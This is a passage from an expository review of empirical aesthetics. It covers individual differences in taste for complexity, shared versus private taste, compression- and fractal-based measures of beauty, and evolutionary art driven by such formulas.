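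Other studies make it unlikely that the disagreement is a fluke of the 30-person sample. *Beauty in the Eye of the Beholder* reports experiments in which researchers scrambled the squares of a regular checkerboard in steps of 10% and altered a grid of short lines in a similar way. Most people favored either the ordered versions or the random ones. *Beauty in abstract paintings* reports at least three groups of viewers with different tastes, and image properties were more closely linked to beauty ratings within a group than across all viewers. Viewers differ in a similar way over fractal patterns.

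### How two tastes can average to a hump

Güçlütürk and colleagues describe their inverted U as the result of combining the two groups. That is plausible, but two straight lines can't do it, because the average of two straight lines is another straight line. In their two-group model, each unit of complexity lowers liking by about 0.285 in the larger group and raises it by about 0.434 in the smaller one. The average slope for all 30 people is therefore

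(20 × −0.285 + 10 × 0.434) / 30 = −0.045

which is a line that falls very gently from one end to the other, with no hump. For the average to have a hump, at least one group's curve must bend.

Suppose that patterns come in five levels of complexity, and that two groups of the same sizes rate them as follows.

| Level of complexity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (20 people) | 6 | 6 | 5.5 | 4 | 2 |
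| Group B (10 people) | 2 | 4 | 5.5 | 6 | 6 |
| Average of all 30 | 4.67 | 5.33 | 5.5 | 4.67 | 3.33 |

Group A's ratings never rise with complexity, and group B's never fall. The average still peaks at level 3, which is neither group's favorite, because each group's ratings change little near its preferred end and drop much faster towards the other. If the ratings changed in equal steps between the same end points (6, 5, 4, 3, 2 for group A and the reverse for group B), the averages would be 4.67, 4.33, 4, 3.67 and 3.33, and the peak at level 3 would disappear.

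Level 3 is a decent compromise in this example, since everybody rates it 5.5. The average is a poor guide to the other levels, though, particularly for the smaller group. A score that reproduced the average row exactly would correlate at 0.88 with group A's ratings and at −0.26 with group B's. It would therefore tend to be higher for levels that the ten people in group B, out of 30 in total, like less.

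The example also suggests another reading of the upright U. If these 30 people each had to choose one favorite, as Phillips and colleagues' participants did, group A would pick level 1 or 2 and group B would pick level 4 or 5. Nobody would pick level 3, even though it has the highest average rating, so the same people could produce an inverted U in one experiment and an upright U in another. Phillips and colleagues recorded only one choice per person, so their data can't show whether this happened.

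None of this refutes Berlyne's idea about individual minds. He expected people to differ in the balance of order and complexity that suits them best, as Van Geert and Wagemans (2021) note in *Order, Complexity, and Aesthetic Preferences for Neatly Organized Compositions*. Perhaps everyone has an inverted U, but some people's peaks lie near or beyond one end of the range of complexity that Güçlütürk and colleagues used. The bend that an inverted U requires would be consistent with this. But a theory with a different peak for each person predicts very little until someone has measured the peak, and it gives no reason to expect medium complexity to be best for everybody.

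### How much of taste people share

Complexity is only one respect in which tastes might differ. A more general question is how much of people's liking for any set of pictures is shared.

Vessel and Rubin (2010), in *Beauty and the beholder*, compared preferences for photographs of real scenes with preferences for abstract images they had made. Chamberlain reports that agreement between viewers, calculated from the correlation between every pair of people, was 46% for the scenes and 20% for the abstract images. Each viewer's choices in the first half of the session matched their choices in the second half well for both kinds of image, so viewers had definite preferences among the abstract images that other people mostly didn't share.

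Vessel, Maurer and colleagues later used a wider range of pictures in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts* (2018) and found much more agreement about faces and natural landscapes than about buildings and art. Chamberlain puts the agreement at 66% for faces, 29% for landscapes, 12% for architecture and 8% for art. In a second experiment, the same people judged both landscapes and building exteriors. They again agreed more about the landscapes, although they were equally consistent in their own judgments of both. Vessel and colleagues suggest that faces and landscapes have mattered to everyone's behavior in similar ways, whereas the importance of a building or a painting depends more on personal experience.

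An account of the study from the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics (2018) overstates the disagreement in saying that one person's favorite artwork "was likely to be another person's least favorite". Low agreement means that one person's favorite is a poor guide to another's, not that their tastes are opposite.

Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, divided taste into a shared part and a private part. They had 95 young women rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 men's faces from 1 to 7, then rate them all again a week later. A single disagreement could come from a passing mood, but if one woman rates a painting unusually high both times, her opinion of it is probably stable.

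Among the women who rated according to their own taste, differences between artworks that they agreed on had a variance of 0.460, and stable differences in how individual women responded to particular artworks had a variance of 1.342. The private share of taste is therefore 1.342 / (1.342 + 0.460), or 74%. It rises to 79% if a general tendency to give high or low ratings also counts as taste. For faces, the corresponding shares were 36% and 44%. Leder and colleagues summarize the private share as about 75% for abstract art and 40% for faces.

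They told the other half of the women to rate each picture as people in general would. For faces, the average ratings of the two halves correlated at 0.98, so the women knew very well which faces others would find attractive. For artworks the correlation was only 0.64.

These percentages depend on what people look at and who they are. If the faces were all equally good-looking, viewers would agree less and taste would look more private, so Leder and colleagues chose pictures that had received a wide range of ratings in earlier tests. Their participants were similar in age and sex, and most were psychology students from one university. A more varied group might well have agreed less.

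Private taste doesn't seem to be mainly inherited. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations* reports that genetically related people rate images only slightly more alike than unrelated people. Genes had a larger influence on how closely a person's taste followed the group's.

### The ceiling on a single score

An aesthetic measure that gives each picture the same score for every viewer can capture only shared taste. We can estimate this limit from Leder and colleagues' figures.

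The variance in one woman's ratings of the artworks on one day comes mainly from shared taste (0.460), her private taste (1.342), and changes that don't last the week (0.653). A tiny session effect brings the total to 2.461. The best possible single score for all viewers would match shared taste exactly, and it would account for 0.460 / 2.461, or 19%, of the variance in her ratings. Its correlation with her ratings would be the square root of that fraction, 0.43. A score that also captured her private taste perfectly would account for 73% of the variance.

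| | Abstract art | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for one score for everyone | 19% (*r* = 0.43) | 50% (*r* = 0.71) |
| Limit for a score fitted to one viewer | 73% (*r* = 0.86) | 79% (*r* = 0.89) |

A better formula cannot raise the limits in the first row. Even if Birkhoff's and Berlyne's successors found exactly the right definitions of order and complexity, a single score for everyone would still miss most of what makes a person prefer one abstract painting to another. It would miss much less of what makes a person prefer one face to another.

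As with the OASIS images, averaging hides this ceiling. Two women's ratings of the artworks correlated at only about 0.2, but the average ratings had a reliability of 0.92.

A score could therefore correlate at well over 0.9 with average ratings of abstract art but at no more than 0.43 with a typical viewer's ratings. A museum choosing a poster for the public might reasonably care about the average, but someone choosing a picture for their own wall would not. The gap also matters for models trained on pooled ratings, because pooling removes the information about who liked what.

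### Meaning and familiarity

Vessel and Rubin think that people agree about real scenes largely because the scenes mean similar things to them. Most people have pleasant associations with a beach and unpleasant ones with a rubbish dump. An abstract image has no agreed meaning, so each viewer supplies one. In further experiments, Vessel and Rubin showed real scenes in settings that played down their meaning, and preferences for those scenes became highly individual too.

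In the Association for Psychological Science's *In the “I” of the Beholder*, Vessel says that an image's personal meaning to a viewer can affect their judgment far more than any feature of the image.

One of the main attacks on Berlyne was also based on meaning. Colin Martindale tested Berlyne's theory and published his conclusions in 1990. Chamberlain cites this work as showing that what a picture means to people often far outweighs visual properties such as complexity. If so, an inverted U might be real but of little use for predicting which pictures people like, except among pictures with roughly the same meaning.

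Researchers often use abstract shapes to keep meaning out, but viewers can still see meaning in them, even when the experimenter controls the number of ripples. Some of Phillips and colleagues' participants said that the granite lumps reminded them of hearts, faces, rocks or parts of the body.

People tend to like things more after seeing them repeatedly, an effect that the psychologist Robert Zajonc described in 1968 and called mere exposure. But liking eventually falls again if the exposure goes on for long enough. Familiarity also changes how complex things seem. Forsythe and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people rated nonsense shapes as less complex once they had got used to them. The same picture can therefore move along Berlyne's curve as a viewer becomes familiar with it.

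Forsythe and colleagues' own study used 260 simple pictures of objects, with a different group of 30 students rating each quality. They found little sign of an inverted U between complexity and beauty. Beauty ratings depended slightly on objective complexity and on how often people encountered the object in daily life, but not on how familiar it was. People may be familiar with butterflies, for example, without seeing them often. The direction of the frequency effect is unclear because the paper reports a negative coefficient but also states that people found rarely encountered objects less beautiful.

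Exposure might even explain part of the preference for symmetry, which seems the most likely to be universal. Chamberlain cites a 2018 study by Huang and colleagues in which adults and four-year-olds both paid attention to symmetrical patterns, but only the adults preferred them.

### Order and complexity in tidy pictures

Van Geert and Wagemans (2021) tested order and complexity together, using photographs of neatly arranged objects, such as tools laid out in rows, like those on blogs such as Things Organized Neatly. These pictures are less artificial than polygons and less varied than art. In an online study, 421 people chose the picture they preferred in each of 100 pairs. The researchers had tried to match the two pictures in everything except order and complexity. Later, 84 of these people rated all 184 pictures for how ordered, complex, soothing and fascinating they were.

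Perceived order and perceived complexity were almost unrelated across the pictures (*r* = −0.07), so their effects could be separated. People chose the more ordered of two pictures more often when the difference in order was larger (*r* = 0.35). Differences in complexity had no clear effect on choice.

The other two ratings suggest why. Pictures were more fascinating when they were more ordered and when they were more complex. These two effects were about equally strong and together accounted for 60% of the variation in fascination. More ordered pictures were also more soothing, but more complex ones were less so. People tended to choose the more fascinating picture and also the more soothing one, so the two effects of complexity may largely have cancelled out.

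This partly supports both Birkhoff and Eysenck. Birkhoff's formula, which divides order by complexity, correctly predicts the direction of both effects on soothingness, and Eysenck's, which multiplies them, does the same for fascination. But both formulas imply that the effect of order depends on how complex the picture is. Van Geert and Wagemans found no such dependence for soothingness and only a borderline one for fascination. For these pictures, adding the two effects worked about as well.

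Viewers disagreed here too. One picture was a clear favorite in 61 of the 100 pairs, but no picture got more than about 80% of the votes. Personality explained only a small part of the differences between people. Those who scored higher on a questionnaire about their need for structure chose the more ordered picture more often (*r* = 0.27), and those who were more open to new experiences chose the more complex one more often (*r* = 0.22).

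Van Geert, Ding and Wagemans (2025), in *A cross-cultural comparison of aesthetic preferences for neatly organized compositions*, compared 356 native Dutch speakers from the first study with 220 native Chinese speakers. The two groups made quite similar choices overall. Both tended to prefer the more ordered pictures, but complexity was related to preference differently in each group. The ratings of order and complexity came from Western participants, most of them Dutch speakers, so the Chinese speakers may have perceived the pictures' complexity differently, or perceived it the same way but differed in how much they liked it.

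## Compression, entropy and fractal dimension as measures of beauty

Birkhoff needed separate rules for polygons, vases and poems. Information theory, the mathematical study of messages and how far they can be shortened, seemed to offer a single set of rules, because a computer can measure the information in any digital image. Later researchers used information theory to redefine order and complexity, and others used fractal dimension, a quantity from geometry.

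### A blank, a checkerboard and noise

In 1948 Claude Shannon defined entropy as the average uncertainty about the next symbol in a message. If symbol *i* turns up with probability *p*ᵢ, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

The simplest way to measure an image's entropy is to treat each pixel as a symbol and look only at how common each shade is. An image with one shade has an entropy of 0, since there is nothing to guess. An image with equal amounts of black and white has an entropy of 1 bit per pixel.

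Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces an image. Unlike the entropy of the shades, it depends on how the pixels are arranged. The table compares three pictures, each 256 by 256 pixels (65,536 pixels).

| Picture | Entropy of its shades | Kolmogorov complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Blank white | 0 | Very low ("all white") |
| Checkerboard | 1 bit per pixel | Very low ("alternate black and white") |
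| Random black and white noise | 1 bit per pixel | About 65,536 bits, as long as the picture itself |

The checkerboard and the noise have the same entropy. Javaheri Javid, Blackwell and colleagues make this objection to entropy as a basis for aesthetics in *Correlation Between Human Aesthetic Judgement and Spatial Complexity Measure*. The two pictures differ in Kolmogorov complexity, because the checkerboard has a short description and almost no random picture does. There are 2^65,536 possible pictures of this size but fewer than 2^65,526 programs shorter than 65,526 bits, so fewer than one picture in 1,024 has a program that saves more than 10 bits.

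No general method can find the shortest program for every picture, so researchers estimate that program's length from the size of a compressed file. Together, the compressed file and the software that unpacks it form a program that reproduces the picture, so the shortest program can't be longer than the two combined. But the estimate can be much too high. If we turned the binary digits of pi into black and white pixels, ordinary compression would find no pattern, even though a short program can calculate the digits.

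File size is a good guide to how complex a picture looks. *Comparison of Outlier-Tolerant Models for Measuring Visual Complexity* (Carballal, Fernandez-Lozano and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which 240 people rated the complexity of 800 images, including artworks, decorative designs and photographs. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.74 with the images' GIF file sizes.

A score that rises with compressed file size ranks random noise as the most beautiful image, and a score that falls with it ranks a blank image highest. Few people would agree with either ranking, so most proposals combine complexity with some measure of order.

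### Order as information saved

The first proposals came from the information aesthetics of the 1950s and 1960s, whose main figures were Abraham Moles and the German philosopher Max Bense. They treated order as redundancy, the part of a message that can be predicted from the rest, and complexity as entropy. Bense started from Birkhoff's ratio of order to complexity, while Moles multiplied the two.

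To compare the two forms in a simplified version, let *h* be a picture's entropy as a fraction of the maximum possible, and let its redundancy be 1 − *h*. The ratio (1 − *h*)/*h* grows without limit as the picture approaches a blank. The product *h*(1 − *h*) is 0 for both a blank picture and pure noise and peaks at *h* = 0.5, forming an inverted U like Berlyne's. But if *h* depends only on how often each shade occurs, the product gives its top score to every black-and-white picture with 11% black pixels, whether those pixels form a portrait or random specks.

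Rigau, Feixas and Sbert (2007), in *Conceptualizing Birkhoff's Aesthetic Measure Using Shannon Entropy and Kolmogorov Complexity*, avoid this problem by using both quantities. They start with the uncertainty in the artist's palette, which is the entropy of the shades multiplied by the number of pixels. Order is the amount by which the picture's Kolmogorov complexity falls short of this, and their version of Birkhoff's measure is

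M = (initial uncertainty − Kolmogorov complexity) / initial uncertainty

The noise scores about 0, because knowing how its pixels are arranged doesn't shorten its description. The checkerboard starts with 65,536 bits of uncertainty, but a tiny program can generate it, so it scores nearly 1, the maximum. A picture with a black left half and a white right half scores just as well. The formula therefore scores noise sensibly but ranks some of the dullest patterns highest, much as Birkhoff's rules did with the square.

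Rigau and colleagues applied these measures to paintings by Mondrian, Pollock and van Gogh, and set out a wider family of ratios in *Informational Aesthetics Measures* (2008). *Informational Dialogue with Van Gogh's Paintings* (2008) reports that the values match the different styles in van Gogh's work fairly well. This is evidence that the measures can describe a style, but testing whether people find the higher-scoring paintings more beautiful would require ratings from viewers.

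### Complex pictures that are easy to take in

In 1998 the computer scientists Penousal Machado and Amílcar Cardoso suggested that we enjoy finding a compact mental representation of a complex image. A face or a fern has a lot of detail, but symmetry and repetition make it easy to take in. Machado and Cardoso looked for images with high image complexity (IC) and low processing complexity (PC), the effort of making sense of what we see.

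The measure estimates both quantities by compressing the image with some loss of quality, then dividing the error by the compression ratio, as Romero, Machado and colleagues explain in *Computing Aesthetics with Image Judgment Systems* (2014). An image that shrinks to a tenth of its size with an error of 5 has a complexity of 0.5. One that shrinks only to a quarter of its size with an error of 8 has a complexity of 2.

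For image complexity, Machado and Cardoso used JPEG compression, which exploits only local regularities. For processing complexity they used fractal compression, which describes parts of an image as altered copies of other parts and so can exploit repetition anywhere in it. They didn't claim that the brain works like this, only that fractal compression was closer to human perception than JPEG was. They also measured processing complexity at two levels of detail, PC₀ and then the finer PC₁, because people notice more as they go on looking. The full formula is

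value = IC^*a* / (PC₀ × PC₁)^*b* × 1 / ((PC₁ − PC₀) / PC₁)^*c*

The first part is the ratio of image complexity to processing complexity. The second part raises the value of images whose processing complexity changes little as detail increases. The exponents *a*, *b* and *c* set how much each part matters.

Machado and Cardoso tested the formula on Maitland Graves's Design Judgment Test, which dates from the 1940s. It has 90 items, each with two or three similar abstract designs. The answer counted as correct is the design that follows Graves's principles and that art teachers agreed was superior. Guessing gives an average score of 48.3%. They tried every combination of exponents from 0.5 to 2 in steps of 0.1, and the formula scored between 54.4% and 73.3%, with a mean of 64.9%. Of the human averages that Romero and colleagues cite from one earlier study, the highest is 64.4%, for final-year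 fine art graduates.

The mean is well above chance, but the extremes are weaker evidence. Someone guessing would score 54.4% or better about one time in seven, and the 73.3% is the best result from 4,096 combinations, chosen after the answers were known.

Romero and colleagues warn against concluding that the formula judges designs as well as an art graduate. It is also unclear whose taste the test represents. When the Portuguese employment service gave it to randomly selected people, they averaged 50.8%, hardly better than guessing. A formula could therefore score very well on this test and still predict poorly what most people like. Machado and Cardoso also had to cap the formula's terms before using it to evolve pictures, so that the search would not settle on white noise or plain white.

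In *The Aesthetic Quality Model*, Krpan and van Tilburg (2022) tested a related idea on viewers. They propose that complexity makes a pattern beautiful mainly when the pattern is also orderly, because people then think that making it took skill and creativity. Each pattern was a 6 × 6 grid with 12 black squares and 24 white ones. The entropy of the shades is therefore always 0.918 bits per square, and any difference in beauty has to come from the arrangement.

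In the first study, 193 people rated 45 patterns. Krpan and van Tilburg measured complexity by counting corners, and randomness by breaking each pattern down into regular waves and counting the strong ones. Among the more orderly patterns, an increase of one standard deviation in corners was associated with a rise of 0.23 standard deviations in rated beauty. Among the more random patterns, there was practically no association (0.01).

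The second study used 40 new computer-generated patterns, ten for each combination of high or low complexity and high or low randomness. Krpan and van Tilburg converted each person's ratings into ranks, for 168 people. Among complex patterns, the orderly ones ranked about 4.2 places higher for beauty than the random ones. Among simple patterns, the gap was only 0.7 places, which could easily be due to chance.

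People also rated how much skill and creativity each pattern showed, and these ratings statistically accounted for part of the effect on beauty. That alone is weak evidence, because someone who likes a pattern may rate it highly on everything. Two further experiments manipulated the impression of quality directly, and Krpan and van Tilburg report that these supported their explanation. They did not preregister any of the four studies. Their explanation concerns the appearance of skill, since a computer had made the patterns by swapping squares at random and keeping the swaps that brought the patterns closer to its targets.

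This result supports Eysenck's multiplication better than Van Geert and Wagemans's study of tidy pictures, where the two effects mostly added together. The results may differ because of the pictures or because of the question. Krpan and van Tilburg asked about beauty, while Van Geert and Wagemans asked about fascination and soothingness.

### Value in the observer's learning

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber also bases beauty on compression, but in his theory the observer does the compressing. In a series of papers from 1997 onwards, he argued that an observer finds one pattern more beautiful than comparable ones if it has the shortest description given what the observer already knows. A beautiful pattern need not be interesting. A pattern is interesting while the observer is still learning to describe it more briefly, which Schmidhuber calls compression progress.

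Suppose a viewer first needs 1,000 bits to describe a tiled floor, then notices that one motif repeats in four orientations and needs only 400. The progress is 600 bits. On the next visit the viewer has nothing left to discover, so the progress is 0, even though the floor hasn't changed.

The theory explains why blank pictures and noise are both dull. The description of a blank picture is already as short as it can be, and no amount of study shortens a description of noise. The theory also predicts that interest fades with familiarity, and that novices and experts will enjoy different things because they have different amounts left to learn. The findings on repeated exposure in the previous section fit the theory fairly well, but they also fit less specific theories of boredom.

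A direct test would need to show that viewers like a picture more when they learn more from it. This is much harder than correlating ratings with file sizes, because experimenters can't directly measure the length of a person's mental description. They would have to infer it, perhaps from how well people remember or predict the pattern before and after studying it. The theory also doesn't give a picture a fixed score, so experimenters can't make a single highest-scoring picture and show it to people.

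### Fractal dimension

A fractal has similar structure at many scales, like a coastline whose bays contain smaller bays. Its dimension, D, describes how much fine structure it has compared with coarse structure. Researchers usually measure D by laying a grid over the pattern, counting the boxes that contain part of it, and repeating with smaller boxes (Spehar, Walker and Taylor, 2016, *Taxonomy of Individual Variations in Aesthetic Responses to Fractal Patterns*). The number of boxes counted, N, grows in proportion to (1/L)^D, where L is the width of a box.

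Halving the box size doubles the number of boxes needed to cover a straight line, so its fractal dimension D is 1, and quadruples the number for a filled area, so D is 2. A wiggly line falls in between. The number of boxes grows by a factor of 2.46 at D = 1.3 and 2.83 at D = 1.5.

Several studies reported that people like the middle of this range best. *A Complex Story* (Street, Forsythe and colleagues, 2016) summarizes the claim as a preference for values of 1.3 to 1.5, whether the patterns come from mathematics, artists or nature. Some researchers suggest this preference evolved because savannah landscapes with a similar dimension offered early humans food and shelter.

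Street and colleagues tested the claim on more than 400 people in Europe, North America, Central Asia and Africa. Each person chose between the patterns in 57 pairs, drawn from a set of 81 patterns with fractal dimensions from 1.1 to 1.9. The patterns were "statistical" fractals, in which only the general character of the structure repeats. Their fractal dimension and compressibility had a correlation of 0.93 in absolute value, so for this set the two measured nearly the same thing.

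The most popular dimension overall was 1.2, just below the predicted range. Men's choices also peaked at 1.2, while women's peaked at 1.6 and varied little across the range. None of these preferences was strong. With 57 choices spread over nine dimensions, the average was 6.3 per dimension, and the actual figures ranged from 4.7 at 1.8 to 6.9 at 1.2.

Street and colleagues still conclude that the mid-range preference appears universal. They cite a statistical model in which people chose the mid-range pattern from a pair more than 80% of the time. That figure is hard to reconcile with choice counts that peak outside the range and differ so little.

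Spehar and colleagues found the expected peak in average liking, but individual preferences varied. In their first experiment, 278 students compared cloud-like gray textures, black-and-white versions of them, or only their outlines. The three kinds of image look different, but average liking peaked at intermediate values of D for each, which suggests that people were responding to the fractal structure itself. About half of the students followed the average pattern, while 20% preferred the smoothest images, 20% preferred the most jagged, and 10% had no clear preference.

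In the second experiment, 50 students each saw five kinds of image, including mountain skylines and landscapes in relief. Average preference again peaked in the middle for four of the five kinds, but now only 32% of individual preferences did when the researchers sorted them by eye, and 21% when an algorithm sorted them. Most people's tastes carried over from one kind of image to another, so the disagreement between people wasn't just noise. As with the two groups in Güçlütürk and colleagues' study, the average preference for the middle came largely from people who preferred one end or the other.

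The claim also fails for exact fractals, which repeat the same shape precisely at each scale. When Bies and colleagues asked 42 students to rate such patterns, average liking rose with dimension and then levelled off. Liking rose with dimension for 76% of the students and fell for the other 24%, and neither group preferred intermediate dimensions.

A second experiment, with 18 students, helps explain why. The Koch snowflake is an exact fractal made by repeatedly adding smaller points to a triangle. It is highly symmetrical, and the students liked it about equally with five repetitions or six. They also saw an asymmetrical pattern called a golden dragon. With 10 repetitions it got low ratings at every dimension, but with 17 it got much higher ratings at most of them. The number of repetitions doesn't affect the theoretical dimension, so two dragons with the same D could get very different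 ratings. Order, which D doesn't measure, seems to make a high dimension more enjoyable.

Even among fractals, the best dimension depends on the viewer and the kind of pattern. *Bringing nature indoors* reports yet another trend, in which its patterns, including the fractal ones, became less appealing as they became more complex.

### One artist at a time

These measures do much better when they only have to match one person's judgments of one kind of picture. *The Enigma of Complexity* (McCormack, Cruz Gambardella and Lomas, 2021) compared several of them on images that artists had made with their own software and then scored. One set was 1,774 images of forms that grow from simulated cells, made and scored by the computer artist Andy Lomas. The other was 53 abstract line drawings from a system that McCormack designed. The table gives each measure's correlation with the artist's scores.

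| Measure | Lomas's forms | Line drawings |
|---|---|---|
| Image complexity (JPEG error and file size) | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| Structural complexity | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| Entropy of the shades | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| Number of contour lines | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Fractal dimension | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Closeness to a fractal dimension of 1.35 | −0.39 | −0.46 |

A correlation of 0.87 is very high for a formula with no training. Part of it may come from easy cases, because Lomas's scale used 0 for forms that had failed to grow or that he hadn't rated. The same measure has a correlation of only 0.27 for the line drawings, where counting contours works best.

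The last row is a direct test of the mid-range claim, and both correlations are negative. McCormack and colleagues print the dimension of only one image from Lomas's set, and it is about 1.85. If most of the others are similar, they lie well past the supposed peak, where the formula gives lower scores to images with higher dimensions. Lomas tended to like the higher-dimension images slightly more.

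McCormack, Cruz Gambardella and Krol (2023), in *Creative Discovery using QD Search*, report a similar success with a different drawing program. Its designer ranked 255 randomly generated drawings by preference, and the researchers compared the ranking with 14 image measures. Structural complexity matched the ranking best, with a correlation of 0.72. The computer calculates it by blurring the image, reducing it to black, gray and white, and compressing it, so larger shapes count but fine texture mostly doesn't. Picking the best of 14 measures exaggerates the fit a little, but with 255 drawings, luck would rarely produce a correlation above 0.2.

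Structural complexity had reached only 0.36 on the earlier line drawings, even though both sets were abstract drawings traced by moving particles. A measure can match someone's taste without capturing the reason for it, as long as it rises with whatever that person likes within one set of pictures. If Lomas likes intricate growth, and intricate forms need larger files, file size will rise with his scores. The artist who scored the 53 line drawings gave higher scores to those that contrasted dense and sparse areas, which compressed file size doesn't specifically measure.

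The link can also disappear when different people judge the images. In a follow-up survey, 201 volunteers compared pairs of images from these sets. For Lomas's forms, neither his own scores nor any of the measures predicted which images they liked. That result is uncertain because some 5,300 comparisons were spread over more than 4,000 images and two different questions, so most images came up only a few times. The small set of line drawings gave more reliable rankings. For those drawings, the artist's scores had a correlation of only 0.16 with the volunteers' liking, and a formula that reproduced his scores exactly would have had the same correlation.

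Choosing a measure because it matches someone's ratings is a simple form of learning from them. Such a measure can help an artist quickly sort thousands of candidates, provided they resemble the ones the artist has rated. A search for the highest score may lead to pictures unlike those. When McCormack and colleagues selected drawings for structural complexity alone, the selected drawings looked much alike, with large circles, dense ink and similar textures.

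## Evolving pictures to maximize a formula

Evolutionary art makes pictures by repeated selection and random variation. In the systems that Richard Dawkins, Karl Sims and others built in the 1980s and early 1990s, a person looked at each batch of pictures and chose the parents of the next. People tire of this quickly, so some researchers used an aesthetic measure to choose the parents instead. Their experiments tested what happens when pictures are evolved to maximize a formula for beauty, long before anyone trained an image model to raise an aesthetic score.

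### Breeding expressions

In most of these systems, a picture starts as a mathematical expression. The computer puts each pixel's coordinates, x and y, into the expression and turns the resulting number into a color or a shade of gray. The expression x gives a smooth fade from one side to the other, and sin(10x − 10y) gives diagonal stripes. Longer expressions can include functions that generate clouds, marbling or fractals.

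The computer then runs a loop:

1. It draws the picture for every expression in the population, which is random to begin with.
2. It calculates the aesthetic measure of each picture. This is the fitness function, the score that decides which candidates survive.
3. It picks parents, for example by drawing three expressions at random and keeping the one with the highest score.
4. It recombines pairs of parents by swapping parts. Replacing the 10x in sin(10x) with x × y, for instance, gives sin(x × y).
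5. It mutates a few of the offspring by replacing part of an expression with something random, then starts again with the new population.

Nobody has to look at the pictures until the search ends. A small change to an expression can alter every pixel, so the search can soon reach pictures unlike any in the first batch.

### Contrasts that follow a bell curve

The mathematician William Ralph analyzed hundreds of artworks and found that in many of them, including works by Cézanne and Seurat, the contrasts between neighboring points follow a bell curve. *Evolutionary Image Synthesis Using a Model of Aesthetics* (Ross, Ralph and Zong, 2006) turned this finding into a fitness function.

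The computer first measures how sharply the color changes at each pixel. It takes the logarithm of each change, because our senses respond roughly logarithmically, and skips pixels where nothing changes. Then it counts how common each size of response is, giving more weight to the larger ones, which presumably attract more attention. Finally it compares these counts with a bell curve that has the same mean and spread:

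deviation = 1000 × Σ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of responses in the *i*th interval, and *q*ᵢ is the share the bell curve predicts. A perfect match has a deviation of 0.

This is evidence about what painters do, which may differ from what viewers like. Photographs usually fit the curve badly, so the measure would score most of them poorly, including ones people find beautiful.

Ross and colleagues evolved populations of 1,000 expressions for up to 50 generations. When they selected only for low deviation, the pictures scored very well but were "inevitably bland and boring", because a narrow range of colors makes the bell curve easy to match. They therefore added a second goal, to match the colors of a chosen image such as a Monet. In one run they chose the Union Jack, whose flat colors fit the bell curve badly. One of the evolved pictures had a smoky haze between its colored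 bands, which lowered its deviation.

Ross and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the pictures evolved with both goals and some tuning were visually interesting. Without the bell curve, the pictures were chaotic or bland and rarely appealing. But some pictures with unusually poor scores were fascinating. These are the researchers' own judgments; they did not collect ratings from viewers. The measure seems useful for steering a search away from bad regions, but not for picking out the best picture.

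### Three formulas and their average

In *Comparing aesthetic measures for evolutionary art*, den Heijer and Eiben (2010) ran the same system with four fitness functions. Three were a version of Machado and Cardoso's ratio of image complexity to processing complexity, the bell-curve measure, and closeness to a fractal dimension of 1.35. The fourth was their plain average.

They did 10 runs for each fitness function, each with a population of 200 and 10 generations. They saved the five highest-scoring pictures from each run, 50 per function, and scored every set with all four functions. The table gives the mean scores for each set.

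| Pictures evolved for | Machado and Cardoso | Bell curve | Fractal dimension | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machado and Cardoso | 0.096 | 0.246 | 0 | 0.114 |
| Bell curve | 0.035 | 0.562 | 0 | 0.199 |
| Fractal dimension | 0.030 | 0.061 | 0.136 | 0.076 |
| Average of the three | 0.049 | 0.194 | 0 | 0.081 |

The columns use different scales, so scores are best compared within a column. Pictures evolved for Machado and Cardoso's measure average 0.096 on it, about three times as much as pictures evolved for either of the other two formulas. Pictures evolved for each of the other single measures also score higher on that measure than the other pictures do.

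We would expect that from selection. But if all three formulas were good guides to the most beautiful pictures, a picture that scored near the top on one should also do well on the others. In effect, den Heijer and Eiben used each formula as a held-out score for pictures evolved on the others, a check that developers of image models now use too. The table has no row for random pictures, so we can't tell whether raising one measure lowered the others or left them unchanged.

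All 150 pictures that the system had not evolved for the fractal measure scored 0 on it. Most of the 50 that it had evolved for the measure seem to have scored 0 too, since their mean of 0.136 and standard deviation of 0.305 are about what we would see if eight of them scored a little over 0.8 and the other 42 scored 0. This may be why the search did so badly. If nearly every picture in the first batch scores 0, selection can't favor the ones that are closer to the target.

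The fractal formula that Den Heijer and Eiben print doesn't match their description of it. The formula is 1 − |1.35 − D|, with negative values set to 0, and they write that only pictures with a dimension D between 1.1 and 1.6 get a positive score. But the printed formula gives 0.75 at both ends of that range, and 0.35 even at D = 2. A score of 0 would need a dimension of at most 0.35 or at least 2.35, which is hardly plausible for 150 pictures. The zero scores fit the text better than the formula, so the program probably used something steeper, such as 1 − 4|1.35 − D|, or a cut-off at 1.1 and 1.6.

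This affects den Heijer and Eiben's conclusion that the fractal measure is too narrow to be universal. The pictures evolved for other measures may well have had fractal dimensions outside the range, but how badly they score depends on the choice of where the score falls to zero. A gentler slope would have given many of them respectable scores.

Averaging the three measures into a combined score did not produce a compromise between them. The bell-curve measure gave much larger numbers than the other two and made up about 80% of the combined score of the pictures evolved for it. Those pictures looked much like the ones evolved for the bell curve alone, yet their combined score was only 0.081, compared with 0.199 for the bell-curve pictures. Chance could have strongly affected the results of ten short runs, but they show no benefit from using the average as the target. Den Heijer and Eiben suggest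 rescaling the measures before averaging them.

### A style for each formula

The pictures evolved for different formulas were easy to tell apart. Those for Machado and Cardoso's measure tended to be simple and fairly varied, and often had primary colors and the look of 1960s pop art. Den Heijer and Eiben suspect that the JPEG compression in the formula favored those colors. The bell-curve pictures were abstract, with gradual progressions of color, and many resembled the surface textures used in computer graphics. The pictures evolved for fractal dimension relied heavily on the system's built-in fractal functions and varied less.

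Den Heijer and Eiben conclude that the differences in style come directly from the measures, because they kept everything else the same. This holds for comparisons within their system, but Machado and Cardoso's earlier pictures, evolved with their own measure, looked somewhat different. Den Heijer and Eiben attribute this to a different set of functions and a different way of coloring. The highest-scoring picture that a search finds therefore depends on both the formula and what the generator can easily draw.

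A recognizable style could help an artist who wants one, but it is a bad sign for a general measure of beauty, since beautiful pictures don't all look like pop art or computer textures.

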